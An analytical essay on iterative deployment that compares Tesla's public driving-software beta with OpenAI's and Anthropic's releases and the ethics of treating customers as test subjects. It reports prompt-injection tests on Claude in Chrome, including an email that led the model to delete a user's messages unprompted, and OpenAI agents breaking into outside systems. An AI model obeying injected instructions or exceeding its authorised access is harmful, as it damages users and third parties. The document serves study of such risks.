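# Paying customers as test subjects in iterative AI deployment

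## How companies learn about safety from their customers

In iterative deployment, a company releases successive versions of a system to users and uses what it learns from each version to make the next one safer. Makers of driving software and makers of AI models both work this way. In both industries, companies often learn how safe a product is from customers who pay to use it.

In October 2020 Tesla sent a beta version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to a small number of car owners. According to Teslascope's *Release Notes*, which reproduce Tesla's text, the update was limited to cars in the company's Early Access Program and enabled them to change lanes off the highway, choose forks to follow the navigation route, steer around other vehicles and make left and right turns. Tesla warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told drivers to keep their hands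 on the wheel. According to Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech*, the package that included the beta cost $8,000 and was about to go up to $10,000. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, described the recipients as "expert and careful drivers" and promised a slow rollout, but also wide release by the end of that year. Some of them posted videos in which their hands were not always on the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, regarded the release as an expansion of an existing driver-assistance system and said it would monitor the technology closely.

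Tesla counted 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*. That count includes people who bought the software outright, some of them years ago, and Tesla does not disclose how many customers pay the current US price of $99 a month.

### Why makers want field data

Field data are records of how a system behaves in ordinary use rather than in tests. Companies want these records because a test covers only situations that someone thought of. For example, engineers can repeatedly stage a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, on a closed track or in a simulator, but only if one of them has thought of that situation.

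After OpenAI opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers in June 2020, people misused it in ways the company had not focused on. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with a later model, for malicious code. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) also describes spam promoting dubious medical products and people using the model to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of the model's outputs because it thought propagandists would want long articles, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations of its policies.

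Even fairly thorough internal testing cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic began a pilot of a browser extension that lets its Claude model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email so that the model carries them out. Anthropic's staff tried 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% of the time with them. Those rates cover only attacks the testers had thought of. Anthropic said it ran the pilot because it could not reproduce internally the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears there, and because attackers keep inventing new methods.

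None of this settles how a company should collect the data. The common ways of doing so put quite different people at risk.

### Shadow mode, public beta and staged rollout

In shadow mode, software processes live inputs and the maker records its decisions, but the software does not carry them out. Tesla announced in 2016 that its new cars would run driving software this way while their owners drove. The software's mistakes are recorded but add no danger to anyone on the road. The maker receives the data and decides when the software runs, and the owner probably cannot tell whether it is running on a given day.

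In deployment simulation, a language model developer has an unreleased model answer real past conversations to predict how often it will misbehave once released. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the older model's reply from a recent conversation, generating a new one with the candidate model, and searching the results for misbehaviour. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, after removing account identifiers, and used only those of people who allow the company to improve its models with their data. These people never receive the new replies, so the risk is mainly to their privacy, and they can opt out by refusing permission beforehand.

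Replaying past sessions to test a new model is harder with agents, which act through tools such as files and web services, because a replayed action could do real damage. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used agents, it had another model imitate the tools' responses instead of connecting the new model to live systems.

A public beta is a release to customers of a version the maker describes as unfinished. In Tesla's 2020 beta, the software controlled the car, so Tesla got data from a test that put drivers, passengers and bystanders at risk. Bystanders here are people a system endangers although they neither use it nor agreed to its use. A driver could stop the software in one car by taking over, if there was time. Tesla could withdraw it from every car, and the regulator could step in if it found an unreasonable risk. Bystanders, such as a cyclist in the next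 lane, had no way to stop the software and could only keep away from the car.

Harm from Anthropic's browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, falls first on the user. In one of the company's tests, an email posing as an employer's request for "mailbox hygiene" led the model to delete the user's messages without asking for confirmation. The new defences stopped that particular attack. The extension also takes screenshots of the pages it works on, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that these can capture other people's private information. In the side panel's current default mode, Anthropic can keep a copy of the latest screenshot as part of an automated safety check. Users can halt a task or withdraw access to a site, an organisation's administrator can switch the extension off for all staff, and Anthropic can withdraw it entirely.

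A staged rollout is a release that widens step by step, with the option to stop or go back between steps. The term describes the pace of a release, not the condition of the product, so a public beta can also be a staged rollout, as both of these were. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), the browser extension went to 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan on 26 August 2025, to 10,000 on 16 September, to the rest of the waiting list on 29 September, to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to every paid plan on 18 December. The 16 September expansion came with longer workflows that continued in the background, and the November one with scheduled tasks and the option to approve a plan once and let the model finish it alone. Both steps therefore added users and gave the model more independence at the same time, which makes it harder to tell what a month with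 few problems at the previous stage had established.

Anthropic dropped the beta label from Claude in Chrome for its paid plans in 2026, after its defences had improved a good deal. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the evaluation first developed for the pilot succeeded against its newest models. On the harder evaluation that replaced it, with all safeguards running, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against Claude Opus 5. The company trains its models on a library of attacks gathered from automated attackers, outside specialists and monitoring of real use. It does not say what share comes from each source, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from customers.

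Anthropic decided for itself when to move from one stage to the next, but companies that want to run driverless cars in California must meet state requirements first. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules under which a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to deploy commercially. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles of driving for light vehicles. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Bystanders bear some of the risk at every stage, as do the safety driver in the first and paying passengers in the last. The company collects the data but must report collisions, system failures, hard braking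 and cars stuck in traffic to the DMV, which can restrict a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it drives in.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

A Tesla owner supervising "Full Self-Driving" falls outside those rules, because the law treats a system that helps a driver differently from one that replaces the driver. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* defines the six levels of the usual scale by who is responsible for driving.

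| Level | What the system does | Who is responsible for driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must watch the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives, and may ask the driver to take over | The system, with the driver available on request |
| 4 | Drives within a limited area | The system; nobody needs to be at the wheel |
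| 5 | Drives on all roads in all conditions | The system; nobody needs to be at the wheel |

A robotaxi, which carries passengers without a human driver, operates at Level 4, while Tesla customers' cars operate at Level 2, however much of the driving the software does on a typical trip. NHTSA tells buyers that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times. Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). It renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but still calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

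A company's legal duties when testing a driving system depend heavily on the system's level of automation. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the rules that the state adopted in April, applies to systems at Levels 3 to 5. A company testing one of these must first try it under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it will use, and must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The person in the driver's seat must be the company's employee, contractor or designee, and the company must certify that person's competence to the state. The company may give members of the public a ride in a test vehicle but may not charge them for it. These testing rules place no such duties on a company whose customers supervise a Level 2 system on the same streets. The distinction has some logic, since a Level 2 car always has a responsible human in it, but it applies the lighter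 rules to the system that depends more on an ordinary driver's attention.

### Buyer, supervisor and source of data

The Tesla owner in October 2020 was a customer, a safety supervisor who had to notice and correct the software's mistakes in time, and a source of data, since each drive could show Tesla where the software worked and where it did not. Subscribers in Anthropic's pilot were in much the same position. They paid $100 or $200 a month, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. In its current guidance, Anthropic asks users to stop the task and report it if the model starts opening unexpected sites or talking about unrelated things. Anthropic also tells them, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including purchases and sent messages.

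Customers who supervise an unfinished machine are paying to do what is normally a paid job. Test drivers earn a wage, and the specialists who attack AI models to find their weaknesses generally charge for their time. Customers also take on responsibility for the outcome. The company earns revenue from a stage of development that would otherwise be a cost.

These customers pay for the product, and testing and their other roles come with it. Tesla's package already included highway lane changes and a feature that fetches the car from a parking space, and a Max subscription includes a good deal besides a browser extension. Some roles are easier to decline than others. ChatGPT users can keep their conversations out of OpenAI's simulations and still use the service, and many of them pay nothing. A driver with a Level 2 system must either supervise it or switch it off.

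Opinion on the practice divides roughly three ways. Some hold that only real use shows how a system fails, so releasing it and learning from the results is itself a safety measure. Critics see the practice as research on people without the usual protections for research subjects. A third group accepts learning from customers but wants companies to widen access only as evidence of safety builds up. The groups disagree about whether a paying customer's agreement amounts to informed consent and about what companies owe to bystanders. They also disagree about the facts, including what silent running can reveal, how much use it takes to encounter a rare failure (a serious fault too infrequent for ordinary testing to be likely to find), and whether companies interpret and report their field data correctly. Another question is how far experience with cars applies to frontier models, the general-purpose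 AI models at or near the most capable of their time.

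## The case that only real use shows how a system fails

People who hold this view think that a company that keeps a system away from users until it seems finished will probably release a more dangerous one, because nobody will have seen how it fails. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the idea at a conference in November 2026, after the company's AI agents had gone out of control and broken into the systems of several companies and of government bodies. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of New York Times reporting, Altman called those incidents lessons and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

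### OpenAI's argument from continuity

The fullest version of the argument is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, developers can learn little from the systems they already have, so the best they can do is practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

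If that is right, today's model is similar enough to the next one that its faults are worth knowing about. OpenAI does not believe that theory and laboratory experiments can find them all. By using a model, people show the company what they want from it, including things it should refuse, and where it goes wrong, which helps the company design the next model's safeguards. Gradual releases also give the public time to adjust to each step. OpenAI concludes that, in a continuous world, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

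OpenAI qualifies this argument. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which is a fairly large concession given how much the argument relies on the models being similar. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might then limit them to trusted users or constrained settings, or release tools that a model has built but not the model itself.

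Critics doubted the continuity premise in particular. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised most of OpenAI's statement but listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible jumps among the company's products. He worries most about a future change after which current safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. Greater capability could cause both. A model's usefulness could rise smoothly through such a change, so a smooth record to date is weak evidence that none is coming.

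Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. But some of OpenAI's new systems may differ a great deal from anything it has released before.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the statement but disputed its account of GPT-2. OpenAI had released that model in stages, sharing lessons at each, so Brundage considered it an early case of iterative deployment. If the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake, people who urge caution over a new model must first show that they are not repeating it. Nolan reports that Brundage thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would stop a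 release: "otherwise, just keep shipping".

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI's best evidence comes from its experience with GPT-3's outside users. In March 2022, OpenAI wrote that deployment had improved its understanding of safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone". By then it had stopped hundreds of people and groups who were misusing the model, often in ways it had not expected. It had also come to think that short posts that draw attention to misleading content might be a greater risk than long propaganda.

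OpenAI also learned from customers' use that its tests were poor. Some academic benchmarks of the time measured only whether a model linked certain jobs with men or women, while others grouped every kind of offensive text together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write. OpenAI therefore built its own measures, along with classifiers that detect content such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. It then used the classifiers to filter the training data of later models, so problems found while customers used one model affected how OpenAI made the next.

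OpenAI also learned about demand from its customers. For its research into long-term alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people want, it had developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow users' intentions. Developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original GPT-3. OpenAI took this as a sign that safety and usefulness often go together, but warned that they would not always. It gave the example of automated copywriting, which could suit the copywriter and still make public information worse.

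This account of learning from use is believable, and Brundage was its first-named author, so at least one prominent critic of the 2025 statement accepts the basic idea. But it is a company's description of its own work, and it includes no figures for how much this learning reduced harm.

### Tesla's argument from numbers

Tesla makes a similar argument that relies more on the size of its fleet. In October 2015 the company switched on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in customers' cars. The cars had a camera, radar, a ring of other sensors and a permanent wireless connection. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) describes how Tesla collected data from cars that were steering or changing lanes automatically, trained its algorithms on the data, tested the results and used them in later software. "When one car learns something, they all learn it,"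 Musk told reporters. He also described each driver as an "expert trainer" for the system.

A company's test drivers cover a limited number of miles, mostly on roads it has chosen, while customers drive wherever they need to go, and sooner or later one of them will meet an overturned lorry or a flooded junction. *Master Plan, Part Deux* (Musk, 2016) gave the fleet's learning rate as just over 3 million miles a day. Musk expected regulators worldwide to require about 6 billion miles before approving true self-driving. At that rate the fleet would have needed about five and a half years, and a small test fleet would have needed far longer.

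Musk also argued that Autopilot was already much safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or lawsuits. But some customers will use the system incorrectly, and the people around them will share the risk. Autopilot had also been driven far too little to establish a difference in death rates. American roads had one death for every 89 million miles in 2015, and Autopilot was about to pass only twice that distance.

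Tesla's use of the word "beta" shows a similar difficulty, because Musk defined it in two ways. In a tweet of July 2016, which appears in CleanTechnica's *What Does Tesla Autopilot “Beta” Mean?* (2016), he defined it as any system with less than a billion miles of real-world driving. Ten days later, in the master plan, he wrote that Tesla used the label to discourage complacency and would remove it once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle. A fleet can drive a billion miles without becoming any safer, so the test could end at very different times depending on which definition Tesla used.

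### The cost of waiting

If use makes a system safer, delaying its release has a downside, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND tried to calculate for cars. Their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not save lives under any conditions they tried. At best the death tolls were similar, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million extra deaths.

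Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of them.

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

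A simplified formula shows where the difference comes from. If automated cars drive a share *s* of all miles, and their death rate is lower than human drivers' by a fraction *r*, they prevent roughly *D* × *s* × *r* deaths a year, where *D* is the number of people who would otherwise die. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to government figures in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026). Cars that were 10% safer and drove a fifth of all miles would prevent 2% of those deaths, or about 730. Cars that were 90% safer and drove four-fifths of all miles would prevent 72%, or about 26,000. The early cars therefore save relatively few people themselves. Most of the benefit comes decades later, because early release gives adoption a 20-year head start.

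The result depends heavily on how fast cars can improve without wide release. If small test fleets could have made them nearly perfect by 2025, waiting would have meant five years without cars that few people owned and that were only a little safer, so it would have led to few extra deaths. Kalra and Groves found similar death tolls only where safety improved rapidly without widespread deployment, and they thought such conditions implausible. That was their own judgement and not a finding of the model, which calculates deaths from the user's assumptions about how quickly cars improve and spread (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*).

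Waymo's record since then is some evidence against their judgement. The company runs its own robotaxis rather than selling cars to the public. It reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), which is close to the standard in RAND's strictest policy. But this figure is for serious injuries, not deaths, and Waymo serves selected cities, whereas RAND's hypothetical cars eventually do most of the country's driving. Waymo also carried paying passengers on public roads while it improved its system. Its experience suggests that a company can make substantial progress without asking ordinary drivers to supervise an unfinished system, but not that private testing alone could have achieved the same result.

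Early crashes could also undo the benefit of early release. Groves told Said (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, that deaths for which the public was unprepared might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". That would cancel the head start in the table. RAND's model does not predict such a reaction, so a user who expects one has to enter slower adoption manually. Kalra thought that a backlash could lead to the greatest loss of life, and that the right standard probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) reproduces a passage in which the report favours "a middle ground", a rather more cautious position than the usual summary of the study gives.

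A longer wait might not prevent the backlash either. The Progressive Policy Institute cites a survey in which, despite Waymo's figures, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one.

Russ Martin, of an association of state highway safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative" in an interview for *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017). Martin said nobody had agreed on how to measure the safety of automated vehicles or compare them with human drivers. Kalra conceded much the same to Said, saying that no one yet knew how to demonstrate that a car had reached the required level. A manufacturer can therefore use the study to support releasing a car that is already safer than the average driver, but not to support releasing a car of unknown safety to find out how safe it is, which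 is closer to what happens in a public beta.

There are also ethical objections. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) raises the possibility that deaths among car occupants fall while deaths among cyclists rise, which people might reject even if total deaths fell. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, also treats a net reduction in harm as only a starting point in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*. Bailey and Erickson argue in *Selling AI* (2019) that promises of lives saved draw attention away from other ways of reducing road deaths. Comparing early and late automated cars cannot show whether another policy would save more people for the same money.

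Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, when the report appeared. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work, which went through peer review.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

A company can justify release as a safety measure only if it sees the failures that occur, the failures are survivable, it fixes them, and it had no safer way to find them.

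A company can learn only from the failures it notices. OpenAI could watch how people used GPT-3 because they reached it through the company's own interface, yet in 2022 it was still asking what kinds of incident it might be missing. Its internal studies of the model's social effects often "raised more questions than answers". OpenAI caught hundreds of misusers, but that number is little help in estimating how many went undetected.

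GPT-3's known failures were mostly survivable, since OpenAI could cut off a customer who sent spam. Road crashes are harder to accept because they can kill people, even if society and the industry survive them. RAND argues for releasing self-driving cars early even if they cause some deaths, as long as human drivers would have caused more.

Frontier models may eventually fail in ways that are much harder to recover from. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says a model at this level needs stronger safeguards. Nolan reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned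 in 2025 that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers had fully dealt with them.

Mowshowitz thinks it strange to go ahead with a release in response to serious uncertainty about it, especially if the company cannot undo the release. A powerful enough model, for example, might escape the company's control. He still supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but only if companies use it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI now accepts the need for some limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that developers must keep building smarter AI.

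OpenAI has fairly good recent evidence that it can fix what it finds. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests from them. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, trained them to do better, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production.

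Automated cars may be harder to fix, because a repair for one unusual situation may not help with the next. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that such situations decide whether automated vehicles are safe, and that recent recalls suggest the industry might be failing to deal with them.

The claim that nothing short of customer use would have revealed the failures seems the weakest of the four. OpenAI wrote that its experience with the long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but the failures appeared during internal use, before customers had the model. Finding some of GPT-3's problems did not require customers either. OpenAI admits that it filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have because it thought of the model as an internal research artefact. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and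 neural science at New York University, told Nolan that the 2025 statement was an excuse to release products without first testing them properly in isolation.

The argument for learning from customers is strongest for misuse and for rare situations. A company's employees are unlikely to think of every fraud that a stranger with something to sell will try. Tesla can similarly argue that some situations are so unusual that only a very large fleet will encounter them. The argument is weaker for faults that staff or paid test drivers would find in ordinary work.

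Companies also have a reason not to look very hard for alternatives to public release. Mowshowitz regards OpenAI's approach as "primarily a business case" and considers it essentially a coincidence that safety currently favors the same approach. Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But running a longer internal trial to see whether it finds the same faults as public use would delay the revenue from a release.

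## The case that this is research on people without research protections

If a company needs its customers to find out how a product fails, critics can fairly ask why it does not treat them as research subjects. Elon Musk said that Tesla's staff could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions, "hence public beta". *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021) cites this remark in arguing that the company was running a test. Most of these critics accept that somebody has to try new technology, but they object that those who do lack protections that an American university would normally give to volunteers in a low-risk psychology study.

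### What the Common Rule covers

In the United States, protections for research subjects come mainly from the Common Rule, a policy that many federal departments share. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation, which can include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by interacting with them, changing something in their surroundings, or using private information that identifies them.

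Tesla's beta looks quite like this, because the company changed how people's cars drove, recorded what happened and used the records to improve the software. But the rule binds only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. HHS's *Assurance Process FAQs* explain that an institution doing such research with HHS support must give the government a written assurance that it will comply. A company that pays for its own product development usually has no such obligation.

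Companies can also say that they are not seeking generalizable knowledge. An engineer who wants to know whether a new version of a program turns left more reliably than the old one is improving a product, and may have no interest in adding to science. Product improvement is hard to separate from research because the revised rule does not define "generalizable knowledge." In its guidance on the rule, Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College advises each institution to write its own definition.

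Food and Drug Administration rules apply even to drug companies that pay for their own trials. The rules define research, according to Marshall University, as an experiment involving a "test article", such as a drug, and one or more human subjects. The United States therefore already requires private companies to protect the people on whom they test some dangerous products, but it has not extended the requirement to driving software or language models.

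A study under the Common Rule normally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that can approve the study, require changes or reject it. At least one member whose main concerns are not scientific must be present when the full board votes. The board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, partly through sound research design, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. It generally reviews riskier studies again at least once a year.

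The board can also suspend or end a study associated with unexpected serious harm to its subjects. Institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", which seems to include a cyclist hit by a test car.

Tesla could release the beta without any such board weighing its risks against its benefits or deciding what would end it. NHTSA can act against an unsafe product, but usually only after it is on the road. The gap in reporting is smaller, because NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes in which automation was in use.

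Applying the Common Rule to product releases would not address every concern about AI. Under the rule, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks. A board reviewing a trial of a new language model could consider possible harm to its users, but probably not how later models built on the results might affect employment or security.

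AI researchers do not reliably report these protections even in published studies. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) estimated that about 9% of papers at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, collected original data from people. Roughly 26% of those papers reported independent ethical review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI), and 18% reported consent. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, used a language model to read the papers, and some researchers may have obtained review or consent without mentioning it. These researchers set out to publish their work, and a product team has less reason than they did to think about research ethics.

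### What the critics want

Jason Millar and Caitlin Heppner of the University of Ottawa want to bring some of medicine's rules into public testing. Their 2023 paper, *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, calls a technology safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing. This definition covers driver assistance, even though carmakers tend to describe it as a convenience, as well as the algorithms that decide what people see on social media.

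Their first principle is informed consent, which would at least require telling people that they are part of an experiment and giving them a real chance to refuse. Their second is the standard of care, which means that people in a test keep the best protection already available unless there is good reason to think the new system is at least as good.

They apply the second principle to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior" while Uber's experimental software was driving. The software detected Herzberg but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and neither it nor the distracted safety driver braked in time. The research chief of an insurers' safety institute thought Volvo's system might have prevented the death. The safety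 driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

Millar and Heppner's third principle is better reporting of harm. The industry could agree on a level of harm at which a test must stop, and companies could publish a product's known "side effects", as drug makers do. To show the need, they cite 736 crashes since 2019, 17 of them fatal, in which Tesla's automated driving systems were implicated. Those numbers show that serious harm occurs often enough to be worth recording carefully, but they do not establish that the systems made driving more dangerous, because they do not include the distance driven or a comparable figure for cars without automation.

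The standard of care seems the most useful of these ideas, since a company can apply it without asking every pedestrian for permission. Under it, Uber's obligation would have been clear. Applying it to Tesla is harder, because the software may make owners less attentive. Millar and Heppner cite research suggesting that drivers using automation may look away from the road 33% more. Someone would have to work out whether the software's help makes up for that. Millar and Heppner say they are not asking for randomised trials or heavy testing before release, and they do not specify who should enforce their principles. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but leaves open who would stop a test.

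When Tesla released version 9 of its beta in July 2021, Jake Fisher, who runs car testing at Consumer Reports, complained more directly that owners were "simply paying to be test engineers" without adequate protection. In *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, he and other specialists describe videos of cars missing turns, scraping against bushes and heading towards parked vehicles. Musk had told drivers to "please be paranoid". Consumer Reports had not yet tried the software itself, and owners choose which drives to post, so the videos are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happened.

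The comparison with other companies is stronger evidence. Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo told Consumer Reports that they kept their tests to private tracks, used trained safety drivers, or both. Training is no guarantee, since the Uber test car that killed Herzberg had a safety driver, but many companies supervised their drivers more closely after her death. Fisher wanted Tesla at least to check in real time that owners were watching the road, which it could have done without giving up the beta.

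Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University, applies the complaint much more widely. She argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that software in "continual beta" has turned large groups of people into laboratory populations whom companies watch in real time. Her examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. She regards generative AI as an extreme case, because companies are building it into applications that people can hardly avoid and nobody has a formal duty to consider the possible harm first. Students have used it to cheat, and lawyers have filed briefs citing cases it invented. Taylor wants regulators to update their definition of experimentation to include digital testing.

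Some of this uses the word "experiment" loosely. Many inventions have had unforeseen effects, and a student who cheats with a chatbot is not part of a systematic investigation in any ordinary sense. The description fits better where a company watches what people do and changes the product in response, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Taylor is also right that much regulation leaves safety to individual users, who are poorly placed to judge a system that its own maker is still learning about.

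### Was Tesla's beta regulated testing?

Two groups of legal and technical specialists argued in 2021 that California's rules for testing automated vehicles applied to Tesla's beta. If they were right, the law already provided some of the missing protections, and Tesla was ignoring them.

In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?*, published by JURIST, Philip Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, base their argument on what Tesla was trying to build. The usual scale of automation comes from a standard by the engineering body SAE International. In its current version, a feature's level depends on its "production design intent", and a Level 4 system remains Level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it for now. Tesla told buyers that its system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".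 Widen and Koopman match that description, phrase by phrase, with the standard's requirements for Level 4.

Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reached a similar conclusion by separating what a system can do now from what its developer hopes it will do. Smith agreed that the beta worked as driver assistance, because it needed an attentive human. But California's rules have a category for testing automated vehicles with a driver, which would be empty if needing a driver were enough to exempt a vehicle.

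Smith had viewed Autopilot, Tesla's earlier system, differently. In 2016 he contrasted Uber's test cars, which were on the road to develop the technology, with Teslas, which were there mainly because their owners wanted to go somewhere. By 2021 Tesla was calling its software "self-driving" and giving an unfinished version to selected customers in order to develop it.

The two arguments differ on the customers' legal role. Smith thought they could count as people "designated by the manufacturer", so Tesla should follow the testing rules. Widen and Koopman pointed out that under the regulations a designee drives the manufacturer's vehicle, and these customers were driving their own. On that reading, Tesla was deploying automated vehicles commercially, not testing them in the legal sense, and it lacked the necessary permit, which would be worse than breaking the testing rules.

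Tesla answered that the software was Level 2 driver assistance. The company said its features "require a fully attentive driver", according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). In letters to the California DMV in late 2020, Tesla wrote that the current software's abilities kept the vehicle at Level 2 and that a final release to the public would also be Level 2. Widen and Koopman considered this carefully worded, since Tesla described what the software could do and avoided the question of what it was for. But Smith noted a weakness in the opposing argument, which was that the version of the SAE standard that California's regulations then used did not contain the passage about test drivers.

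The DMV accepted Tesla's answer and did not require test reports. Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, asked the department whether the beta was a danger to the public. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, replied in January 2022 that the software fell outside the rules because it needed a human operator, Government Technology reports, but that the department was "revisiting" the decision, according to Electrek. If the DMV had applied the rules, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, and report disengagements, the moments when the software fails or a human has to take over.

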